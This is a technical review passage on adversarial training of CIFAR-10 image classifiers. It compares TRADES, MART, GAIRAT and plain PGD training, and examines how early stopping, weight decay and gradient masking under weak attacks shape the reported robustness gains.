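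Later work treats robust overfitting as established but has not agreed on one cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is more severe when the attacker's limit is larger, and relatively mild at 2/255. Other researchers have traced it to noisy labels or to the loss on individual training images. The 2025 paper adds an explanation based on features that several classes share. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists two leading suspected causes from earlier experiments, which are memorisation of non-robust examples and sharp loss landscapes, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply.

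Researchers have also proposed more remedies. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists softened labels and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to both its weights and its inputs. It distinguishes robust overfitting, a gradual decline, from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained with a single-step attack abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. The 2026 paper calls early stopping and weight averaging only partial remedies.

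### Where the TRADES run stopped

The TRADES paper gives a training length of 100 epochs, and Rice and colleagues say that its schedule lowers the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. They found that the released code trains for only 76 epochs, so it stops just after the first drop. When they ran the full 100 epochs, the best checkpoint was the one just after that drop. Anyone who used the released code therefore got early stopping by default.

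To test TRADES without early stopping, Rice and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule in the released code, so that it ran for 200 epochs like their plain PGD training. Robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint, close to the published 43.4%, and 50.6% at the end. They also tried TRADES with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and with its original 100-epoch schedule. Robust overfitting appeared in three of the four combinations of network and schedule. The exception was ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule, where they suggest that the short schedule and the network's lower capacity prevented overfitting.

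The next table sets their two wide networks side by side, with the best checkpoints measured under their own version of the PGD attack.

| Method | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |

TRADES appears to lead plain PGD training by 6.4 points when its best checkpoint is compared with PGD's final one. It leads by only 0.8 points when both methods use their final checkpoints, and plain PGD training leads by 1.8 points, with lower clean error, when both use their best.

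The result was the same under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used. Plain PGD training with early stopping had a robust error of 42.3%, compared with 44.1% for the TRADES rerun and 43.4% for the published TRADES model. Rice and colleagues' standard attack takes only ten steps, but the steps are more than twice as long and the perturbation limit is slightly larger (8/255 instead of 0.031). They found that it caused about one percentage point more error. In their introduction, they compare 43.2% for plain PGD training with the published 43.4% for TRADES and describe the attack as the same, but according to a footnote the 43.2% comes from the stronger attack, so the like-for-like figure is 42.3%.

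Rice and colleagues' plain PGD training more than closed the original 9.6-point gap without changing the loss. Its error was 42.3%, which is 10.7 points below the 2019 baseline's 53.0% and 1.1 points below the published TRADES model's. Early stopping alone reduced error by 8.2 points in their replication, so as a rough estimate it explains most of the 10.7-point improvement. The rest presumably comes from other training differences and chance. The numbers also support the suspicion that the 2019 baseline had overfitted, because its error is much closer to the replication's final 51.4% than to its best 43.2%.

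### Which network each figure belongs to

The paper says that its comparison with TRADES used the same architecture as Zhang and colleagues, but describes it as a wide residual network with 28 layers, while the TRADES network had 34. The "28" is probably a mistake, because the repository's training scripts for CIFAR-100, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with extra images all build the wide network with 34 layers. If 28 is correct, plain PGD training matched TRADES with a smaller network, which would strengthen the result.

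The figures for plain PGD training (42.3%, 43.2% and 51.4%) and TRADES (44.1%, 45.0% and 50.6%) all come from the wide network. The 46.7% and 46.9% in the check described next come from a ResNet-18 and are not comparable with the TRADES figures, because the smaller network alone makes results about 3.5 points worse.

### Choosing the checkpoint on the test set

Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoints in the TRADES comparison by test error, and the lowest of 200 noisy measurements tends to understate the true error. To find out how much this matters, they held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest and chose the checkpoint by its robust error on the held-out images. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint by test error.

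The 0.2-point difference is small compared with the 8.2-point gain from early stopping. It is also within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, about 0.5 points at these error rates. They did not report the same check for the wide networks, but they chose both the plain PGD and the TRADES checkpoints on the test set, so neither method had an obvious advantage.

The 1.8-point lead of plain PGD training is less certain, because it appears to come from one training run per method. The paper's standard deviations measure variation over the last five epochs, not between independent runs.

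### "Virtually all" recent improvements

In their abstract, Rice and colleagues claim that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. In their repository, they drop "virtually" and make the claim about all algorithmic gains over PGD. Their paper's introduction cites logit pairing, feature denoising, a method based on matrix estimation, and TRADES, but of these they report rerunning only TRADES.

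TRADES was among the strongest published methods, so a plain PGD model that matches it with early stopping also does at least as well as any weaker method. This is a reasonable argument for the broader claim, but it compares only scores. A method with a lower published score might still have improved on plain PGD training in its own experiments, and might do so again if both were stopped at their best. Only a rerun could show whether early stopping explains that method's gain.

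The claim also doesn't cover MART, which is not one of the four methods. MART's reported lead over plain PGD training was still 5.9 points at the best checkpoints.

### What the other differences leave open

Rice and colleagues compared the two losses only under PGD attacks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' repository lists the published TRADES model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 53.08%, 3.5 points below the headline figure. Plain PGD training would also lose accuracy under AutoAttack, so the comparison could shift in either direction.

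One evaluation suggests that plain PGD training with early stopping did not score well merely because it was tested with a weak attack. According to Rice and colleagues' repository, an AutoAttack evaluation in April 2020 ranked their model fifth overall on CIFAR-10 and first among defences without extra data. However, the CIFAR-10 models they released included a network twice as wide as the one in the TRADES comparison, so the ranking may partly reflect network size.

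The two codebases also differed in weight decay and in batch-norm mode during the attack. Rice and colleagues changed only the schedule when they reran the released TRADES code, so their comparison matched the stopping rule but not all the other settings. The unmatched settings might have favoured plain PGD training.

Plain PGD training can close the original 9.6-point gap without any change of loss, so the gap is not evidence that the TRADES loss is better. One well-trained plain PGD model is enough to show this, despite the experiment's limits. The experiment does not show that the TRADES loss adds nothing. In the MART paper's results, TRADES led plain PGD training by 3.7 points under PGD-20 when both were at their best checkpoints, and later matched comparisons also found a lead. The early-stopped plain PGD model in the MART paper had a robust error of 47.3%, at least four points worse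 than Rice and colleagues' model, although both papers used the same loss and a wide network. That difference is larger than the 3.7-point lead for TRADES.

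## How large is the effect of training settings beside that of the loss?

Changing the weight decay can move robust accuracy more than changing the loss. When Pang and colleagues raised weight decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10, plain PGD training gained 3.5 points under AutoAttack. Switching from plain PGD training to TRADES at a fixed weight decay gained about 2 points. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping erased the TRADES lead, but their plain PGD training used the higher weight decay and the released TRADES code uses the lower one, so plain PGD training had the better setting in that comparison.

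### How the settings varied

Of the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed, four used a weight decay of 1×10⁻⁴, nine used 2×10⁻⁴ and eight used 5×10⁻⁴. The 2×10⁻⁴ value was probably copied from Mądry and colleagues' original code. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, and only TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues stopped training early.

Researchers rarely overlook a difference in network, because papers name the network beside each result. They pay less attention to the other settings, some of which Pang and colleagues had to look up in the released code.

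### One change at a time

Pang and colleagues measured the effect of each training setting by changing one at a time in a base recipe for plain PGD training, modelled on Rice and colleagues'. In the base recipe, they trained for 110 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 105, and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. A WRN-34-10 trained this way reached 86.07% clean accuracy, 56.60% under PGD-10 and 52.19% under AutoAttack. The table gives the effect of each change in percentage points.

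| Change to the recipe (WRN-34-10) | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ | +0.1 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Weight decay 1×10⁻⁴ | −0.2 | −7.2 | −5.8 |
| Adam optimiser instead of SGD | −5.1 | −4.1 | −5.7 |
| Batch size 512, same learning rate | +0.2 | −6.4 | not given |
| Batch size 512, learning rate × 4 | +0.4 | −1.1 | not given |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
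| Softplus activation instead of ReLU | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Batch norm in eval mode during the attack | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Learning rate rises gradually over first 10 epochs | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Weight decay, the optimiser and the batch size had large effects. The other changes moved AutoAttack accuracy by less than a point.

The optimiser probably explains few of the gaps between published methods, because most use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous one. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, scored 5.7 points lower in tests by Pang and colleagues, but they report it at only one initial learning rate, 0.0001, so tuning might reduce that difference.

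Label smoothing spreads a small share of the correct class's target probability over the other classes. On the WRN-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy was highest at a smoothing of 0.2, but PGD-10 accuracy kept rising up to 0.4, the largest value tested. Smoothing can also cause gradient masking, so Pang and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 models with 1,000-step PGD and with SPSA, which estimates gradients using only the model's outputs. A smoothing of 0.2 still raised accuracy under these attacks by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

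Replacing the usual activation function, ReLU, with a smooth version called Softplus raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack by 1.4 points on a ResNet-18 but by only 0.1 on the larger WRN-34-10. The best weight decay can also depend on the activation function. Four other activation functions did much worse at a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, so Pang and colleagues trained those at 5×10⁻⁵.

Batch-norm mode mostly affects clean accuracy. Across six networks, generating the training attacks in eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.2 points. Batch-norm mode therefore accounts for little of the robustness gap between the TRADES code and the code from Rice et al.

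The small gains also overlap. Softplus alone added 0.5 points and a smoothing of 0.1 alone added nearly 0.6, but together they added only 0.8.

### Why weight decay matters more for robust accuracy

Weight decay shrinks each weight slightly at every update, and the effect accumulates. With the usual learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, a weight that received no other gradient would lose about 18% of its size per epoch at a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, and about 4% at 1×10⁻⁴. The first setting is five times the second, though Pang and colleagues describe such values as "slightly different".

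Going from the lower value to the higher raised the WRN-34-10's AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%, but its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. The drop of "more than 7%" that the paper's abstract attributes to the lower value was measured with PGD-10, and it is 5.8 points under AutoAttack.

Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary an image is on, while robust accuracy also requires a margin. If training moves the boundary from 4/255 away from an image to 12/255 away, the image becomes robust, but clean accuracy doesn't change. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through their networks' decision boundaries and saw wider margins with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ than with lower values. They show only a few slices, which illustrate this explanation but don't measure margins across the dataset.

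Overfitting is the other likely reason. A network trained with low weight decay can memorise the attacked training images, which in the earlier training logs harmed robust accuracy while clean accuracy continued to improve. Pang and colleagues found that networks with lower weight decay learned faster at first and then overfitted sooner.

The difference remains with early stopping, since the figures above already come from each run's best checkpoint. In a further test, they moved the drop in learning rate earlier, to epochs 40 and 45, before the networks with lower weight decay began to overfit. Those networks matched the clean accuracy of the network trained with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ but were still less robust.

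Raising the weight decay improves robustness only up to a point. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 17 fixed values from 5×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻³. At low values, robust accuracy on held-out images peaked and then fell. At high values, robust accuracy did not fall, but the network could no longer fit the attacked training images and ended up less robust overall. The best value was 8.9×10⁻⁴, though the network still overfit somewhat.

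The same pull towards zero may explain the batch-size result. Training with 512 images per batch makes a quarter as many updates per epoch as training with 128. If the learning rate stays the same, the weights shrink about as much per epoch as they would with batches of 128 and a weight decay of 1.25×10⁻⁴. The network's PGD-10 accuracy was 50.17%, between the 49.45% for a weight decay of 1×10⁻⁴ and the 52.08% for 2×10⁻⁴. Multiplying the learning rate by four restored the shrinkage and brought accuracy back to 55.49%, but it also restored the size of the gradient steps, so we can't tell which change raised accuracy. The explanation also doesn't fit the result for batches of 64, where adjusting the learning rate recovered only 0.2 points.

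### Loss and weight decay side by side

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES at two values of weight decay, so we can compare the effects of the loss and the weight decay separately. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with ReLU and batch norm in train mode during the attack. WRN-34-20 is as deep as WRN-34-10 and twice as wide.

| Network | Loss | Weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5×10⁻⁴ | Gain from weight decay |
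|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | Plain PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% | 3.47 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% | 2.89 |
| WRN-34-10 | *Lead of TRADES* | 2.22 | 1.64 | |
| WRN-34-20 | Plain PGD training | 49.03% | 53.26% | 4.23 |
| WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 51.18% | 54.22% | 3.04 |
| WRN-34-20 | *Lead of TRADES* | 2.15 | 0.96 | |

On both networks, raising weight decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ improves plain PGD training more than switching to TRADES does. TRADES beats plain PGD training at each weight decay, but plain PGD training at 5×10⁻⁴ beats TRADES at 2×10⁻⁴ by 1.3 points on the narrower network and 2.1 on the wider one.

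Mismatched training settings can therefore account for most of a reported gain. Suppose a research group trains TRADES on a WRN-34-10 at 5×10⁻⁴ and compares it with an older plain PGD model trained at 2×10⁻⁴. The group would report a lead of 5.1 points, but that lead would shrink to 1.6 points if it retrained the plain PGD model at 5×10⁻⁴.

Mismatched settings can also hide a gain from the loss. This probably happened in Rice and colleagues' comparison with TRADES, where only plain PGD training had the higher weight decay. At the best checkpoints, plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack, and TRADES reached 55.0%. With the same mismatched settings, including each codebase's own batch-norm mode, Pang and colleagues measured 56.60% for plain PGD training and 54.58% for TRADES under PGD-10. When they raised the weight decay of TRADES to match, at 5×10⁻⁴, it reached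 57.45%, which is 0.9 points above plain PGD training.

The early-stopping result still shows that plain PGD training can match the first TRADES result, but the 1.8-point lead depends on the difference in weight decay.

Under matched settings, TRADES is slightly more robust than plain PGD training but has lower clean accuracy. In the four matched pairs in the table, its clean accuracy was 1.1 to 2.2 points lower. On a ResNet-18 at 5×10⁻⁴, its accuracy under AutoAttack was less than half a point higher (48.96% against 48.51%), and its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

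The lead also shrinks as weight decay rises, possibly because the TRADES penalty itself discourages overfitting and leaves less of it for weight decay to prevent. The drop on the WRN-34-10 is only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The 1.2-point drop on the WRN-34-20 is less likely to be chance, though it also seems to come from single runs.

### How firm these numbers are

Pang and colleagues ran all their experiments on CIFAR-10, and they caution that their conclusions may not carry over to other datasets or training methods. They did test two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, FastAT and FreeAT, on a WRN-34-10. Raising the weight decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points for FastAT and 1.4 for FreeAT. Plain PGD training gained more than twice as much from the same change. FastAT and FreeAT trained for only 15 and 24 epochs, which may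 have left them less time to overfit.

They report repeated runs only for TRADES at 5×10⁻⁴. Over five seeds, its AutoAttack accuracy on a WRN-34-10 averaged 53.94%, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If plain PGD training varies about as much, chance cannot explain the effect of weight decay and probably doesn't explain a lead of 1.6 points. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points, like those for batch-norm mode and the gradual rise in learning rate, could easily be noise.

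They also chose every checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy and then tested it with AutoAttack. The best checkpoint under one attack may not be the best under the other, and this mismatch could affect one loss more than the other. Under PGD-10 itself, TRADES at 5×10⁻⁴ led plain PGD training by 0.8 points on the WRN-34-10 but trailed it by 0.2 points on the WRN-34-20.

Perturbation size is a smaller complication. Pang and colleagues trained and tested TRADES at 8/255 and at 0.031, the slightly smaller limit in the original code, with five seeds for each. AutoAttack accuracy was 0.3 points higher at 0.031. Their plain PGD results all use 8/255, so they should be compared only with the TRADES results at 8/255.

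The learning-rate schedule raises a more serious doubt. Zhang and colleagues' released TRADES model, trained with a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, scores 53.08% under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the same weight decay, perturbation limit and batch-norm mode, and got 51.85%. The original code drops the learning rate at epoch 75, but Pang and colleagues dropped it at epoch 100. Networks with low weight decay overfit sooner, so the later drop probably hurt them more.

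If so, the table overstates the effect of weight decay on a TRADES run that uses its own schedule. Retraining with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ gave a five-seed average of 54.28%, only 1.2 points above the released model. Pang and colleagues put the improvement from weight decay at about 4 points, but their own results range from 2.0 to 3.8 points, with the largest on the WRN-34-20 in eval mode.

The released TRADES model also scores 0.9 points more than plain PGD training with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ on the same network, and the smaller limit explains only about a third of that gap. So plain PGD training at the higher weight decay beats TRADES at the lower one under the 110-epoch schedule, but may not when each method uses its own schedule.

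### Settings in later work

Weight decay still differed between methods in some work after Pang and colleagues' study. Sridhar, Sokolsky and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation*, proposed a rule for setting the learning rate and tested it on several training methods. Following the original implementations, they used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ for plain PGD training and 2×10⁻⁴ for TRADES. They also used different networks, a ResNet-50 for plain PGD training and a WRN-34-10 for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, the plain PGD baseline scored 42.66% and the TRADES baseline 52.12%, but with these mismatches we can learn almost nothing about the two losses from the 9.5-point gap. The mismatches do not undermine the paper's own claim, because it compares each method only with itself. The rule improved each method by about 0.4 points.

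More recent papers mostly use a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) adopts Pang and colleagues' 110-epoch schedule for some of its experiments and a 200-epoch schedule for its comparison with leading methods. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) trains every method on a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs and reports both the best and the final epoch. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses one 100-epoch configuration for all the methods it compares on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A gap between methods within one of these papers is therefore unlikely to come from weight decay alone, but the schedules differ between papers.

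Using the same value for every method removes the mismatch, but that value may not suit them all. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues concluded in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that no single group of settings works everywhere. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the best fixed weight decay for plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 was 2.1×10⁻³ for a 100-epoch run and 8.9×10⁻⁴ for a 300-epoch run. These optima are imprecise, since they give the best value for 200 epochs as 8.9×10⁻⁴ in one place and 1.6×10⁻³ in another. Pang and colleagues report TRADES results at only two weight decays, so its best value could be above 5×10⁻⁴.

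Ghiasi and colleagues also proposed a rule that adjusts the weight decay at every update to keep its gradient in fixed proportion to the gradient of the loss. On a WRN-28-10, the rule raised the AutoAttack accuracy of plain PGD training to 50.03%, from 45.19% with the best fixed weight decay, and raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points. The 4.8-point gain under AutoAttack is larger than any lead TRADES has in the matched comparisons in the table above, and the rule doesn't change the classification loss.

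Ghiasi and colleagues' baseline was weak, however. Pang and colleagues had reached 52.19% with an ordinary fixed weight decay. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Pang and colleagues used a deeper network and Ghiasi and colleagues held back 10% of the training images. But Ghiasi and colleagues also used a cosine learning rate schedule, which Rice and colleagues had found gives a worse best checkpoint than sudden drops in the rate. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from offsetting the schedule's harmful effect.

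Other studies of training settings address different questions. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) examines models that go through ordinary training and then adversarial training. Choosing the settings separately for each phase reduced adversarial error by up to about 43% compared with using the same settings for both.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, show that when attackers cannot see inside the model, the direction in which to move a training setting can depend on the attack. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against attacks built on a substitute model, while raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against attacks that query the target repeatedly. They treat adversarial training as a rival defence, so their results don't show which loss is better.

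Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark contains an example of a training setting that matters more than the method. They write that they apply weight averaging to every method, but they list plain PGD training both with and without it. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, plain PGD training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.49% with it. NuAT, which uses less compute and generates its attacks in a single step, scored 50.10%. That is 5.8 points above plain PGD training without averaging, but 0.4 points below it with averaging.

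## How much of the reported gain came from weak attacks?

Weak attacks explain all of the gain reported for some loss variants, part of MART's, and almost none of the gain first reported for TRADES. Papers on these losses often measured robustness with PGD-20 or a similar attack, which misses far more adversarial examples on some models than on others. A new loss can therefore raise measured accuracy either by making the model harder to fool or by making it harder for PGD to find the changes that fool the model.

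### How gradient masking works

Under gradient masking, the gradient that PGD follows is zero or misleading, so the attack fails on images that a better search would have changed successfully. The simplest case comes from the size of the logits, the model's raw class scores. If *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k* and *p*ₖ its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k$$

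A model can mask this gradient without becoming any more robust:

1. Suppose the correct class's logit is 11 higher than every other logit. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 0.00002. The gradient is tiny, but PGD keeps only its sign, so the attack still works.
2. Multiply all the logits by 10. The largest logit is still the largest, so the model gives every image the same label as before.
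3. The gap is now 110, and each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a number that small and rounds it to zero.
4. Every term in the gradient is now zero, so PGD doesn't move the image, and the evaluation counts it as robust.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. PGD on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack ensemble lowered it to 40.22%.

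Gradients that don't vanish can also be unreliable. If the loss rises and falls sharply within the allowed box, the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away. Successive PGD steps then point in unrelated directions, and the attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists.

Penalizing differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked inputs can encourage this second kind of masking. TRADES computes its penalty on the input change that the training attack finds. Training can reduce this penalty by making predictions stable across the whole box, as intended, or by making the loss so uneven that the attack finds only harmless changes. Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method with a similar penalty, fell out of use after several analyses found that it masked gradients.

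### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. They designed two new versions of PGD to address both causes and combined them with two existing attacks.

| Part | How it searches | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | Models that seemed robust because of a badly chosen step size |
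| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Models on which cross-entropy gives poor gradients |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | Some models with masked gradients |
| Square Attack | Tries up to 5,000 random changes and looks only at the model's outputs | Models whose gradients are of no use at all |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit. At fixed points in its 100 steps, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

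The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss deals with the scaling problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 10 gives −20/40, which is also −0.5. The targeted version replaces the strongest wrong class in the numerator with a chosen wrong class and adjusts the denominator. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class.

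The four attacks fail on different models. On one defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The defence's paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

### Claimed and measured accuracy in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The table shows five CIFAR-10 models trained with adversarial training. The last, feature scattering, generates its training attacks differently from PGD.

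| Model | Reported | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Reported minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Plain PGD training, early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 57.00% | 53.42% | 4.58 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| MMA | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.44% | 5.74 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% | 23.96 |

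TRADES led Mądry and colleagues' model by 9.4 points in the reported figures and by 9.0 points under AutoAttack. The original evaluation overstated both models' robustness by about the same amount, so the weak attack accounts for only about 0.4 points of the reported gap.

A weak attack can even understate the gain from TRADES. In Pang and colleagues' matched runs on wide networks, TRADES did better relative to plain PGD training under AutoAttack than under the weaker PGD-10.

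The early-stopped plain PGD model scored slightly higher than TRADES under AutoAttack, but Gowal and colleagues identify the PGD model as a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide as the TRADES network.

MMA, which gives each image its own perturbation limit, had about the same reported accuracy as Mądry and colleagues' model but was 2.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The scale of the logits was probably not the main reason, because APGD with an untargeted DLR loss, which is also unaffected by scaling, left MMA at 50.26%. Targeting each wrong class separately reduced that to 41.74%. So for many images, the untargeted attack pursued a class it could not reach when it could have reached another.

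Feature scattering reportedly beat TRADES by about 4 points, but under AutoAttack it scored 16 points below TRADES and 7 points below Mądry and colleagues' original model.

### MART under stronger attacks

Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking against attacks like PGD-20. In their most extreme case, a WRN-70-16 (267 million parameters) trained with MART on CIFAR-10 and extra unlabelled images scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. That set combined APGD on the cross-entropy and DLR losses, with five restarts each, followed by MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn.

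Stronger attacks lower the accuracy of every model, so not all of that 10.5-point drop is specific to MART. Measuring how much of MART's advantage depends on the attack requires a plain PGD model trained in the same way and tested with the same attacks. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the reweighting method MAIL, includes this comparison. The results below are averages over five random seeds for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with each method.

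| Method | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Lead over plain PGD training, PGD-100 | Lead over plain PGD training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.91% | 44.90% | | |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 48.10% | 3.75 | 3.20 |
| MART | 53.50% | 48.40% | 4.59 | 3.50 |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 33.35% | 5.90 | −11.55 |
| MAIL with cross-entropy | 55.25% | 44.22% | 6.34 | −0.68 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 53.68% | 50.60% | 4.77 | 5.70 |

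MART's lead over plain PGD training shrank by about a quarter under AutoAttack. On a WRN-32-10, it shrank by about half, from 6.2 points to 2.9. On that network, MART led TRADES by 0.7 points under PGD-100 but trailed it by 2.0 under AutoAttack.

The leads that remain under AutoAttack probably overstate the variants' advantage over plain PGD training. Wang, Liu and colleagues' plain PGD model scored 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than the ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained with the same method, while their TRADES model scored only 0.9 points lower than Pang and colleagues' TRADES model. Wang, Liu and colleagues used an unusually high weight decay of 3.5×10⁻³ on this network, seven times Pang and colleagues' value, and a lower initial learning rate of 0.01. Those settings may have suited plain PGD training less well than the variants. The change in each lead between attacks is more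 informative, because both attacks were run on the same trained models.

Gowal and colleagues found masking when they replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss in the training attack of plain PGD training. The resulting model was 0.9 points better than the ordinary version under a 40-step PGD attack but 2.0 points worse under their stronger suite of attacks. This experiment doesn't directly explain MART's masking, because MART's margin term is in the loss that training minimises and its attack still uses cross-entropy.

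### Reweighting: GAIRAT and MAIL

The two methods with the highest accuracy under PGD-100 in the table, GAIRAT and the cross-entropy version of MAIL, have the lowest under AutoAttack.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT as a way to stop easy images from dominating training. After 30 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, it weights each image by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model. If *K* is the maximum number of steps and λ is a constant, the weight before normalisation is

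$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\right)$$

With λ = 0, an image that the model misclassifies before the attack starts has a weight of almost 1, and one that withstands every step of the attack has a weight of about 0.00005, so the easiest images hardly affect the loss. The paper reported a lower error than plain PGD training on attacked test images and concluded that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting. That conclusion doesn't follow if the error was lower because the attack was weak.

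Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that one small change to the attack removes GAIRAT's gain. They retrained GAIRAT on a WRN-32-10 without extra data and attacked it with PGD-20, multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from the reported 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against Mądry and colleagues' model, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Under the stronger version of PGD-20 for each model, GAIRAT is 2.8 points behind instead of 7.0 points ahead.

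Adding PGD steps is a poor test for gradient masking. An attack with 200 very small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so it would not have exposed the problem.

GAIRAT's logits being too close together explains this result better than vanishing gradients do. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, its nearest rival 0.9, and the other eight classes 0.5 each. In the gradient formula above, the nearest rival gets only 16% of the total weight on wrong classes, so the attack mostly pushes toward classes it is unlikely to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 87%. Hitaj and colleagues instead argue that the gradients had vanished and the scaling restored them. They cite Croce and Hein's experiment, but there dividing the logits restored the gradient, whereas here multiplying them made the attack stronger.

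Measurements of the logits support this explanation. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) measured the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit on attacked training images. With plain PGD training, the gaps formed two groups, small gaps on difficult images and large gaps on easy ones. With GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA, the gaps clustered around zero. These methods reduced the gaps on easy images without increasing them on difficult ones.

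A small gap doesn't by itself make a model easy to fool, because dividing all logits by 10 would shrink every gap without changing any prediction. Robustness depends on the size of the gap relative to how fast the logits change as the image changes, so Kanai and colleagues also derive a condition that includes this rate. Their robustness tests lead to the same conclusion as the table. Almost all of these methods beat plain PGD training under PGD but were less robust than it against the worst attack in AutoAttack.

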